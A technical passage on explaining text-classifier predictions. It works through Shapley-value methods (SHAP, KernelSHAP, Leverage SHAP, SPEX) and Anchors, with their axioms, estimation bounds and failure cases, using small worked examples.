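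Let $N$ be the set of $d$ words in the document, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The function $v$ is called the value function. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orderings in which exactly the words of $S$ come before word $i$, so the sum equals the average over orderings described earlier.

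For "food is very good", the model returns 1 only when "very" and "good" are both present. Four of the 24 orderings look like this:

| Order of adding words | Output after each word | Word that raises the output |
|---|---|---|
| food, is, very, good | 0, 0, 0, 1 | good |
| good, food, very, is | 0, 0, 1, 1 | very |
| very, good, is, food | 0, 1, 1, 1 | good |
| is, good, food, very | 0, 0, 0, 1 | very |

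Whichever of "very" and "good" comes later in an ordering gets all the credit. Each comes later in 12 of the 24 orderings, so each scores 1/2, and "food" and "is" score 0.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, as Lloyd Shapley proved in the early 1950s. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a word that never changes the output. Symmetry requires equal scores for two words that have the same effect on every subset of the others. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

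The theorem fails without additivity. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to its output for "good" and 0.8 for "excellent". Splitting the total equally among all words that have any effect would give each 0.45 and still satisfy the other three axioms. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, set additivity aside because they never combine value functions. Their calculations are unaffected, but the three axioms they keep no longer single out the Shapley value.

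Uniqueness also doesn't mean the scores fully describe the model. If the model returned 1 when *either* "very" or "good" was present, whichever was added first would get the credit, and the scores would again be 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. These scores therefore don't show whether the prediction needs both words or only one.

### What the model outputs when words are absent

Something has to fill the gaps that absent words leave. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, distinguish three ways of doing this. If $x$ is the document, $r$ a fixed placeholder text and $z$ a text drawn at random from some collection, the three value functions are

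$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S;r_{\bar S}),\quad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E_z\big[f(x_S;z_{\bar S})\big],\quad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E_z\big[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\big].$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent words. The baseline version replaces each absent word with a placeholder such as UNK. The interventional version replaces the absent words with words from a random text and averages the outputs over such texts. The conditional version averages only over texts that have the words of $S$ in the same places.

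To see the difference, take a collection with only two texts, equally common: "food is very good" and "service is rather slow". The scores for the first text are:

| Value function | Output with no words | "very" | "good" | "food" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (UNK) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

In the last row, "food" scores as much as "very". The model ignores "food", but in this collection only the positive text contains the word, so conditioning on it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. All three rows satisfy all four axioms. The null-player axiom does not require a zero score for "food" in the conditional version, because "food" changes $v$ there.

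The conditional scores may suit someone who wants to know what each word reveals about the likely output. The other two versions are better for identifying which words the model used, which is the question in this report's examples, although they often require running the model on unnatural text. Marzouk and colleagues note that researchers introduced these variants mainly to address the conditional version's axiomatic limitations, and that KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, typically computes interventional values.

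### Can an irrelevant word outrank a relevant one?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues on mathematical grounds that Shapley values have properties that may not match what we expect of an explanation. It also compares the scores with established accounts of what people want from explanations and finds that the scores fall short. Kumar and colleagues advise against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

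Huang and Marques-Silva made a more specific objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a sufficient set irreducible if it stops being sufficient when any feature, such as a word, is left out. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score, give a relevant feature a score of zero, and rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, some yes-or-no functions produce such misrankings.

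An irrelevant word can have the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. Suppose the document is "slow but very good", and the model returns 1 unless "slow" appears without both "very" and "good". Keeping "very" and "good" guarantees an output of 1 whether or not "slow" is masked, so they are relevant and "slow" is not. But adding "slow" lowers the output from 1 to 0 unless "very" and "good" are both already present, which happens in only a third of the orderings. The Shapley value of "slow" is therefore $-2/3$, while "very" and "good" get $1/3$ each.

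SHAP can reasonably be defended against this example, because "slow" does count against the prediction and many users would want to know that. Relevance, as Huang and Marques-Silva define it, concerns whether a word helps guarantee the prediction, while the Shapley value measures the word's average effect, so the two need not agree.

Shapley values are harder to defend for double negatives. Suppose a model reads "never fails to impress" as positive, and returns 1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and 0 when only one is present. Masking either word alone overturns the prediction, yet both words have a Shapley value of exactly 0, and better estimation can't change that. This follows from the axioms. The output is 1 with all the words and 1 with none, so the scores must add up to zero. The other words have no effect, so they score 0. Since "never" and "fails" are interchangeable,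 they must score the same, which makes both 0.

Neither problem arises for a yes-or-no model whose output never falls when a word is added. With masking, a set of words is then sufficient exactly when the model returns 1 on those words alone. Adding a relevant word changes the output from 0 to 1 for at least one set of words and never lowers it, so the word's score is positive. An irrelevant word never changes the output, so its score is zero. The running example is such a model, and Kumar and colleagues may have had this sort of narrow setting in mind. Models that respond to negation and contrast, which are common in ordinary language, don't meet this condition.

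*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the subsets that the formula averages over. In game theory, any group of players can form a coalition, but some sets of features arguably shouldn't count when explaining a prediction. The paper concludes that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". This seems too strong, since they behave well on models without negation. *Shapley in Context* (2026) is too optimistic. It proves that baseline Shapley values satisfy further axioms inspired by finance, mostly about monotonicity, and therefore calls them a reliable tool for language models. But extra axioms can't fix the scores in the double-negative example, because the original axioms already force them to be zero.

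### Estimating the scores

The exact formula needs the model's output on all $2^d$ subsets. KernelSHAP avoids this by treating the scores as the solution of a regression. Among all scores $\beta_i$ that add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the Shapley values are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-\big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)\big]\Big)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom ds\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

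KernelSHAP solves this regression on a random sample of subsets, drawn with probabilities proportional to $w$. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) points out that this choice of probabilities is a heuristic and derives better ones from leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression matters to the solution. The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, picks a subset size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$, then picks a random subset of that size. This is almost the same as LIME's sampler. In a document of 35 words, a quarter of KernelSHAP's samples keep or mask exactly one word, compared with about 6% of Leverage SHAP's.

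Their guarantee is for a fixed value function that returns the same number every time. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ satisfy

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2\quad\text{after}\quad O\!\left(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}\right)\ \text{evaluations on average}.$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how badly a sum of word scores fits the model. It is the remaining squared error of the regression divided by the squared size of its fitted part, after allowing for the constraint on the total. In the running example, $\gamma=2$. The bound also assumes that the scores are not all equal, because equal scores would make the denominator of $\gamma$ zero. The double negative breaks this assumption because all its scores are zero.

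With 35 words, 95% confidence and $\gamma=2$, keeping the error within 10% of the length of the score vector requires $\epsilon=0.005$. The main term is then 140,000 evaluations, before an unspecified constant factor. That is a lot for one document, but far more useful than the $10^{96}$ in the bound for LIME. Users usually can't know $\gamma$ in advance.

In tests on eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. The tested code fixes how many subsets of each size it samples. Musco and Witter expect their guarantee to hold for this version but have not formally extended the proof to it. They also report that Chen and colleagues have since proved bounds for KernelSHAP itself. *CUBE* (2025) describes other recent estimators that first fit a proxy model that takes little compute, then use sampling to correct its errors.

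Exact Shapley values satisfy the axioms, but estimates of those values may satisfy them only approximately. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) ran KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets per input on a model that handles images and text, and found gaps when it tested efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. The paper attributes these gaps to noise in the tests, which used only 32 base subsets per input.

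### The default in the SHAP library is not the Shapley value

The SHAP library doesn't use any of these estimators for text by default. According to *Partition explainer*, a notebook in the library's documentation, the default for text and images is an algorithm that groups the input into a hierarchy, such as words within phrases within sentences. It divides the credit between the largest groups, then divides each group's share between its parts, and so on down the hierarchy. The SHAP class documentation calls the results Owen values, after a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. Another notebook, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, calls them "binary Winter values", the version for several levels of grouping.

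The default scores can differ considerably from Shapley values. Suppose a model returns 1 only if "food", "very" and "good" are all present, and the hierarchy splits the document into "food is" and "very good". Each half is necessary, so each gets 1/2. "Food" gets the full 1/2 for its half because "is" doesn't affect the output, while "very" and "good" get 1/4 each. The Shapley value of each of the three words would be 1/3. The three words play identical roles in the model, so the default output violates the symmetry axiom. Owen values have their own axioms, which require symmetry only between units at the same level of the same group.

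The advantage is speed, because with a balanced hierarchy the number of steps in the exact calculation grows only with the square of the number of words. The grouping also makes some sense for text, where neighbouring words often contribute to meaning jointly. But Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't support the library's default text explanations, because it applies to different scores.

### When exact scores are tractable

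Some models have a shortcut for computing exact Shapley values. Among those Marzouk and colleagues analyze, the weighted automaton is the closest to a text model. It reads a sequence word by word, starting with a list of numbers, multiplying it by each word's matrix in turn, and converting the final list into an output. Unlike a TF-IDF model, it can take word order into account.

Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline and interventional Shapley values for weighted automata take polynomial time to compute, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. This holds even if the random texts come from a hidden Markov model, a simple generator that moves between unseen states and emits a word from each. It also holds for linear regression and decision trees. Conditional values are hard to compute in this setting, although *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations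 under Markovian Distributions* (2024) had found them tractable for automata when each word depends only on the one before it.

Recurrent neural networks also process text word by word, but with the common ReLU activation, even their baseline Shapley values, the simplest kind, are coNP-hard to compute. Interventional and conditional values are NP-hard, even if all the words are independent. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore compute any of these values exactly in polynomial time for every such network. Marzouk and colleagues do not analyse transformers, the networks behind current language models.

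These results concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't contradict the bound for Leverage SHAP, which allows an error that depends on $\gamma$. But they mean that for neural networks of any size, users will generally have to accept estimates.

### Scoring combinations of words

A natural way to handle the double negative is to score combinations of words as well as single words, but a text of 1,000 words has about $10^{301}$ possible combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gets around this by assuming that only a few of them matter.

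SPEX rewrites the value function as a sum with one term for each set of words $T$:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no variables. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how strongly the output depends on whether the number of words kept from $T$ is odd or even. The double negative needs only two terms, $F(\emptyset)=1/2$ and $F(\{\text{never},\text{fails}\})=1/2$. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give the Shapley value in the same terms:

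$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

Shapley values don't depend on the coefficients for pairs or other sets of even size. This is why the Shapley values of "never" and "fails" are zero, and why a model that responds only when two words are both present gets the same scores as a model that responds when either is present.

SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero, and that the large ones involve few words, usually fewer than five. Its masks sort the coefficients into a few hundred bins, where most of the large ones should end up alone. Shifting the masks then flips the sign of each coefficient in a pattern that identifies its set of words. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can tolerate some wrong signs. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it and repeats the process to find the next one. With the settings in the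 paper, a text of 1,000 words takes about 38,000 runs of the model.

Kang and colleagues' method works on real models, but they leave the analysis of the whole algorithm to future work. They prove only that decoding a single coefficient succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the set is at most a chosen limit, which they set to five. An earlier method, in *Learning to Understand* (2024), does have recovery theorems. One covers the case where $K$ interactions are spread uniformly over all possible sets and there is no noise. The method then recovers all of them from a number of samples proportional to $Kd$, with a failure probability of order $1/K$. A second theorem allows for noise when the interactions involve few words. But Kang and colleagues report that this method fails in practice because its representation amplifies noise.

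Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicts the model's output on 10,000 random maskings, using $R^2$, the share of the output's variation that the explanation accounts for. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score single words. For one question with 128 sentences of context, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

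ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces the computation by about a factor of ten. They noticed that important combinations tend to contain smaller important ones. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, after they removed one word or image patch from an important combination, the rest was also important more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted decision trees, which are good at finding such nested patterns, to the model's outputs on masked inputs, and computes the coefficients from the trees. It predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model of single words. The number of masks follows a rule of thumb from signal processing that Butler and colleagues say is not directly applicable, so this method has no guarantee either. They also found that the trees do worse when interactions are not nested. A pure double negative is one example,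 because the pair matters while neither word has a coefficient of its own.

Butler and colleagues also say that SHAP's scores can have an $R^2$ below zero on this test, which is worse than always predicting the average. This can happen because Shapley values divide up one prediction, and the axioms don't require them to predict others. For example, if a model returns 1 only when three words are all present, and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. When each word is masked with probability 1/2, the sum of the remaining scores averages 1/2, but the model returns 1 only one time in eight, and $R^2$ is about $-0.9$.

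### Generated text

A chatbot answers a prompt with text rather than a class confidence, so someone must first turn the answer into a number that can be divided among the prompt's words.

Kang and colleagues keep the original answer fixed and measure the log-probability that the model produces it from the masked prompt. When the answer is a single word, they can compare it directly with the alternative, as they did for a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Their value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever". This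 suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also use the probability of the original answer, but without a placeholder. They replace one word of the prompt with each token in the vocabulary and average the resulting probabilities, weighting each token by the probability the model gives it in that context. To score the word, they divide the answer's probability under the original prompt by this average and take the logarithm. This is close to the conditional value function, applied to one word at a time. Scores from removing one word at a time generally violate efficiency. In the running example, removing either "very" or "good" lowers the output by 1, so the scores add up to 2, although the total to divide is only 1.

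These methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Naudot and colleagues instead generate a new answer from each reduced prompt and use embeddings, which represent meaning numerically, to measure how similar it is to the original answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different values. Naudot and colleagues prove that efficiency can then fail, because the values of the intermediate subsets don't cancel in the sum of all the scores if the model gives a new answer each time. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the axioms.

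Storing the answers is a weaker repair than it looks, because the value function they define, though valid, depends partly on chance. If the model ignores a word, the prompts with and without it still get separate random answers, so the word will usually have a non-zero score. The null-player axiom still holds, but only because the word appears to make a difference in the stored answers. Averaging many answers for each subset would reduce the problem but require correspondingly more model calls.

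Naudot and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. It computes Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring words and slides the window along the prompt. They use a four-word example to show that this method violates efficiency and symmetry. Their calculation omits the words outside the window, which their algorithm always includes. The correct scores are 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to 3.25 instead of 2, so their conclusion is still correct.

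In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) write that, to the best of their knowledge, "there is not a well-founded theory" of Shapley values for language models, especially for open-ended text. They argue that such methods come from tabular prediction and need standardised formats or known correct answers. This is a remark in an appendix, not a theorem, and the claim about what the methods need is too strong, since none of the value functions above requires a correct answer. But their main point is sound, because the axioms determine how to divide a number among the words but give no basis for choosing how to turn an answer into that number. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" mean the same, as Rauba and colleagues point out, but a model may give them very different probabilities.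 A prompt word that affects only the phrasing could therefore get a high score under one value function and almost none under another.

Their own method avoids Shapley values. It replaces a word with near-synonyms, generates many answers to the original and changed prompts, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. This handles randomness properly and gives a significance level for each word. The results still depend on the choice of synonyms and on the embedding used to compare the answers. Because the method changes one word at a time, it can also miss effects that appear only when several words change together.

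## Word sets that are sufficient with high probability, as in Anchors

Shapley values can't show whether a prediction needs both "very" and "good" or only one of them. Anchors addresses this question by looking for a small set of words that, when kept, nearly always leaves the prediction unchanged. Its guarantee covers only the randomly changed copies of the document on which it tests the model, and the shortest set that qualifies can leave out a word the model needs.

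### Precision and coverage

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model gives to document $x$, $A$ a set of words in it, and $z$ a random copy. The precision of $A$ is then

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ keeps }A\big).$$

Coverage measures how widely the explanation applies. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the probability that a random copy contains all of $A$ when no words are protected, while Lopardo and colleagues use the share of documents in a corpus that contain $A$. Anchors then tries to solve

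$$\max_A\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\mathrm{Prec}(A)\ge 0.95\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The outer probability allows for sampling error, since Anchors can only estimate the precision. If random copies mask each word with probability 1/2, a set of $k$ words has coverage $2^{-k}$ under the first definition, so the set with the greatest coverage is the shortest. Lopardo and colleagues therefore study the problem of finding the shortest set with a precision of at least 0.95.

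For "food is very good" and the model that requires both "very" and "good", the precisions are:

| Words kept | Precision |
|---|---|
| None, "food" or "is" | 1/4 |
| "very" or "good" | 1/2 |
| "food" and "good" | 1/2 |
| "very" and "good" | 1 |
| All four | 1 |

No single word qualifies, and the only pair that does is "very" and "good", so the correct explanation is also the solution to the problem.

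People seem to find such explanations easier to use than word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict how a model would answer new questions about two images, and to say "I don't know" when unsure. After the students saw one anchor, 93% of their predictions were right for one image and 99% for the other, compared with 58% and 76% after one LIME explanation. They made predictions on about 30% of the questions with an anchor and 54% to 72% with LIME, because they could tell when the anchor did not apply.

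### How Anchors searches

A 30-word document has more than a billion subsets of words, so Anchors builds its sets one word at a time. It tries each word alone, keeps the most precise candidates (ten in the original paper), extends each by one more word, and repeats. Every estimate of precision requires running the model, and Anchors has to choose which candidates to test with more runs.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the slot machine with the best payout. Here each candidate set is a machine. Playing it means running the model on one random copy that keeps the set, and it pays out if the prediction survives. Anchors uses the KL-LUCB algorithm from the work of Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ copies preserved the prediction, the algorithm considers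 a precision $q$ plausible when

$$n\left[\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta .$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $q$ fits the observed share. The limit $\beta$ grows slowly with the number of candidates and rounds. In each round the algorithm draws more copies for only two sets, the leading candidate with the lowest plausible precision and the trailing candidate with the highest plausible precision. It stops when the trailing candidate's highest plausible precision exceeds the leading candidate's lowest by no more than a tolerance, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1. With 95% probability, the precision of the least precise set it keeps is then within 0.1 of that of the least precise set in the true top ten.

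That guarantee covers one step of the search, and a series of nearly optimal steps need not end at the shortest set. Suppose a model requires four words that each occur once. Keeping one of the four gives a precision of 1/8, while keeping an irrelevant word gives 1/16. The difference is less than 0.1, so the search can choose the irrelevant word and still satisfy the guarantee. The search only adds words to candidate sets, so it cannot remove the irrelevant word later. Keeping ten candidates reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

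The final check can also be weaker than its stated threshold would require. Alibi, a toolkit maintained by the company Seldon, has its own version of Anchors. Its code accepts a set if the observed precision is at least 0.95 and the lowest plausible value for the true precision is above 0.90, so it does not establish with high confidence that the true precision is at least 0.95. For text, the default nominal confidence is 90%. At that setting, if the search keeps one candidate at a time, 96 preserved predictions out of 100 are enough to pass, and a set with a true precision of 0.93 reaches that number about 16% of the time. The code also repeats the check after each new batch of copies without correcting for the repetition, which gives a poor set more chances to pass.

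### Masked words and similar words

In the original paper, Anchors replaces words with others of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, so that the copies remain coherent sentences. But Lopardo and colleagues found that the official code did not offer this option. The code replaces words with UNK by default, but users can have BERT, a language model, fill the gaps instead.

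Alibi offers both masking and similar-word replacement, and Seldon's tutorial *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* applies them to the same negative review, "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Masking produced a one-word anchor, "exercise", which is an odd explanation for a sentence that contains "vapid". The tutorial notes that with similar-word replacement, it takes more words to guarantee the negative prediction. One likely reason is that a substituted word can add its own sentiment, while UNK usually does not.

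### What holds for an exhaustive search

The bandit search is hard to analyse, so Lopardo and colleagues study a version of Anchors that examines every non-empty set of words. It keeps the shortest sets that have a precision of at least 0.95 and picks the most precise of them, breaking ties at random.

They compared this exhaustive search, using sampled precisions, with the official code. The two gave identical explanations for simple if-then rules and small decision trees. For three other kinds of model, the average Jaccard similarity (the overlap measure described earlier) was 0.87 to 0.93 on short restaurant reviews and 0.68 to 0.75 on longer Yelp reviews. The theory therefore describes the official code well on short texts but less closely on long ones.

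Their first result simplifies the sampling. For each word outside $A$, the code draws a number of copies from a binomial distribution and then masks the word in that many randomly chosen copies. This is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for every such word in every copy. With $n$ copies, any particular group of $s$ copies has probability

$$\frac{\binom ns}{2^n}\cdot\frac1{\binom ns}=2^{-n},$$

which is also its probability under $n$ coin flips.

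Coin flips produce copies that differ greatly from the original. In a document of 30 words with two protected, a copy loses 14 words on average, and fewer than one copy in 2,000 loses at most five. Precision is therefore a poor measure of how the model responds to small edits, even though Anchors is supposed to describe the model's behaviour near the document.

The second result concerns small errors in estimated precision. Suppose the best set has a precision of at least 0.9875, and every other qualifying set of the same length has at most 0.9625. If the estimates for all sets are off by less than 0.0125, an exhaustive search using those estimates still returns the best set, provided the precision threshold is raised by the largest error. Without that increase, a shorter set with a true precision of 0.945 might have an estimate of 0.955 and be returned instead. The running example easily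 meets both conditions, but they fail whenever two sets of equal length have about the same precision.

The third result gives the number of samples needed for such accuracy. For a document of $b$ words, counting repeats, and $n$ copies for each candidate set,

$$P\Big(\big|\widehat{\mathrm{Prec}}_n(A)-\mathrm{Prec}(A)\big|\le\delta\ \text{ for every }A\Big)\ \ge\ 1-2^{b+1}e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed error, not the failure probability in the optimisation problem. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the fewer than $2^b$ sets and adds up the chances of failure. With 30 words, an error of 0.0125 and 95% confidence, it requires

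$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2^{31}/0.05)}{2\cdot0.0125^2}\approx 78{,}000$$

copies for each candidate set. A single set chosen in advance would need about 12,000, so allowing for a billion sets multiplies the number by less than seven.

The total is still impractical, because 78,000 copies for each of a billion sets means about $8\times10^{13}$ runs of the model. As with the bound for LIME, running the model once on each of the roughly one billion possible masked copies would give the exact answer with far less computation. The theorem justifies studying exact precision in place of sampled precision, but it does not cover the bandit search that people use in practice.

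### A word that disappears when it occurs more often

Suppose "very" occurs several times in a review, and the model still requires only that "very" and "good" each appear at least once. Anchors masks each occurrence separately, so if "very" occurs $m$ times and is not protected, all its occurrences vanish with probability $2^{-m}$. The precision of "good" alone is therefore $1-2^{-m}$:

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of "good" alone | Shortest set that qualifies |
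|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | "very", "good" |
| 3 | 0.875 | "very", "good" |
| 4 | 0.9375 | "very", "good" |
| 5 | 0.96875 | "good" |

When "very" occurs five times instead of four, it drops out of the explanation, although the model's prediction depends on it as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official code 100 times with four occurrences and 100 times with five, and observed the same change, with some variation between runs.

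For a rule that requires several words, the precision of $A$ is the product of $1-2^{-m_j}$ over the required words that $A$ leaves out, where $m_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs. The exhaustive version therefore drops the most frequent required words first, as long as the product stays at or above 0.95. It can drop one word that occurs five times but not two such words, because $(31/32)^2$ is about 0.94. The product in the published theorem omits the multiplicities $m_j$, but the proof uses the correct product.

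The explanation "good" is technically correct because it preserves the prediction in 97% of masked copies, though a formal check of every possible masking would reject it. But it will mislead people, because Ribeiro and colleagues present an anchor as a rule for other sentences too, so that any sentence containing its words will very probably get the same prediction. This model labels "food is good" negative.

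The problem seldom arises in short restaurant reviews, which rarely contain any word more than three times. But in the Yelp reviews that Lopardo and colleagues examined, some words occur more than ten times, and one occurs 75 times. Raising the threshold to 0.99 only delays the effect until the seventh occurrence. Masking all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, would remove the effect, because the precision of "good" alone would then be 1/2 however often "very" occurred.

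Anchors does better when more than one set of words is sufficient for a prediction. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if a review contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, they prove that the exhaustive version of Anchors returns "good", the shorter of the two sufficient reasons. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't show users that "not" and "bad" together would also have been enough.

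### Words the model ignores

Lopardo and colleagues also prove that the exhaustive version with exact precisions never selects a word that has no effect on the model's output. Removing such a word shortens the set without changing its precision, so the algorithm never chooses the longer set.

The proof overlooks the case where the set contains only one word and the model ignores it. The exhaustive version isn't allowed to return an empty set, so it can't remove that word. For a model that labels every text positive, it has to return a single word at random, even though the model ignores every word. Alibi's code avoids this by returning an empty set when the prediction reliably stays the same under random masking with no words protected.

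In less extreme cases, the official code can select words that the model ignores. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a linear model whose coefficient for "indie" was zero, and "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent explanations. They call this misleading for users and suspect that the search procedure is entirely responsible. But sampling error can produce the same fault even in an exhaustive search. If "great" alone has a true precision of 0.951, its estimate from an unlucky sample might be 0.948, which rules it out, while the estimate for "great" and "indie" together from another sample is 0.953.

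### Linear models and confident predictions

A linear classifier adds up a contribution from each word and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. As before, $\lambda_j$, $v_j$ and $m_j$ are a word's coefficient, TF-IDF weight and number of occurrences, and $a_j$ is the number of occurrences that $A$ protects. With intercept $\lambda_0$, the total over random copies has mean and variance

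$$\mu=\lambda_0+\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_jv_j(m_j+a_j),\qquad \sigma^2=\tfrac14\sum_j\lambda_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j).$$

In a long document this total is roughly normally distributed, so the precision is about $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Protecting one occurrence of a word raises the mean by $\lambda_jv_j/2$ and lowers the variance. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search using this approximation selects only words with positive coefficients, starting with those with the largest $\lambda_jv_j$. The result requires the intercept to be no lower than minus half the document's total.

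LIME's score for a linear model is proportional to $\lambda_jm_jv_j$, so it depends on how often the word occurs. LIME measures the effect of removing every occurrence of a word, while Anchors measures the effect of keeping one occurrence fixed, so the two can rank the same words differently without either being wrong.

The proven link between the approximation and exact precision is weak. Even if all words have equal weight and frequency, the bound on the error is $7.15/\sqrt d$ for $d$ distinct words. This is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for documents with up to 51 distinct words. A document would need about 327,000 distinct words to bring the bound down to the 0.0125 that the stability result requires. In the paper's simulations, the approximation is much closer than the bound guarantees, so it is probably sound for most documents, but the theorem does not establish this.

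To test the predicted order, Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic models, which are linear classifiers that also return a confidence, on three sets of reviews. They ran the official code ten times on each document with a positive prediction and compared its explanation with the same number of words from the top of the $\lambda_jv_j$ ranking. The average Jaccard similarities were:

| Documents | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
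|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Confidence below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A similarity of 0.35 means that two sets of equal size share about half their words. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the results confirm the theorem, which overstates the support from the first row on Yelp and IMDB. The agreement on less confident predictions is much better evidence.

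They attribute the difference to ties. When the model is very confident, many short sets meet the threshold, and the official code does not look for the most precise one. Lopardo and colleagues say in their companion paper that the code chooses at random among the sets that qualify.

The choice can be arbitrary. Suppose a review contains seven positive words, once each, with contributions between 1.00 and 1.06, and the intercept is −1.5. The prediction stays positive whenever at least two of the seven words remain. A logistic model would be more than 99% confident that the full review is positive. With no words protected, the precision is $1-8/128$, or about 0.94, just below the threshold. Protecting any one word raises it to $1-1/64$, or about 0.98. All seven one-word explanations are therefore equally precise, so even the exhaustive version has to pick one at random. It would pick the top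 word of the theoretical ranking only one time in seven.

Each of these explanations is sufficient by the Anchors definition. But a user who sees only one of them may conclude that the model relied on that word, when any of the other six would also have been sufficient. For predictions close to the decision boundary, by contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that anchors can be long and apply to very few other cases. For one income prediction with a confidence of 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions, and almost any change to the person's data altered the prediction.

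### Neural networks

Lopardo and colleagues offer only a conjecture for neural networks. Near a given document, a smooth network is approximately a linear model whose coefficients are the network's partial derivatives, the rates at which the output changes with each input. If this approximation is good enough, Anchors should select the words for which the partial derivative multiplied by $v_j$ is largest.

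They tested this on feed-forward networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, trained on the same three sets of reviews. Over all positive predictions, the average similarity between the explanations and the predicted words ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 for restaurants, 0.50 to 0.60 for Yelp, and 0.45 to 0.63 for IMDB. For predictions with a confidence below 0.75, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 where reported. Similarity was not always higher at lower confidence. With the 10-layer network on Yelp, it was 0.78 for confidence below 0.85 but 0.69 for confidence below 0.75.

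This is better than one might expect, because masking half the words moves the input far from the document at which the derivatives apply. The finding also held in a small test where BERT filled the gaps. On 50 restaurant reviews and the 3-layer network, the similarity was 0.83, although the explanations were longer and took ten times as long to compute. But all these networks take TF-IDF input, so the results may not carry over to language models.

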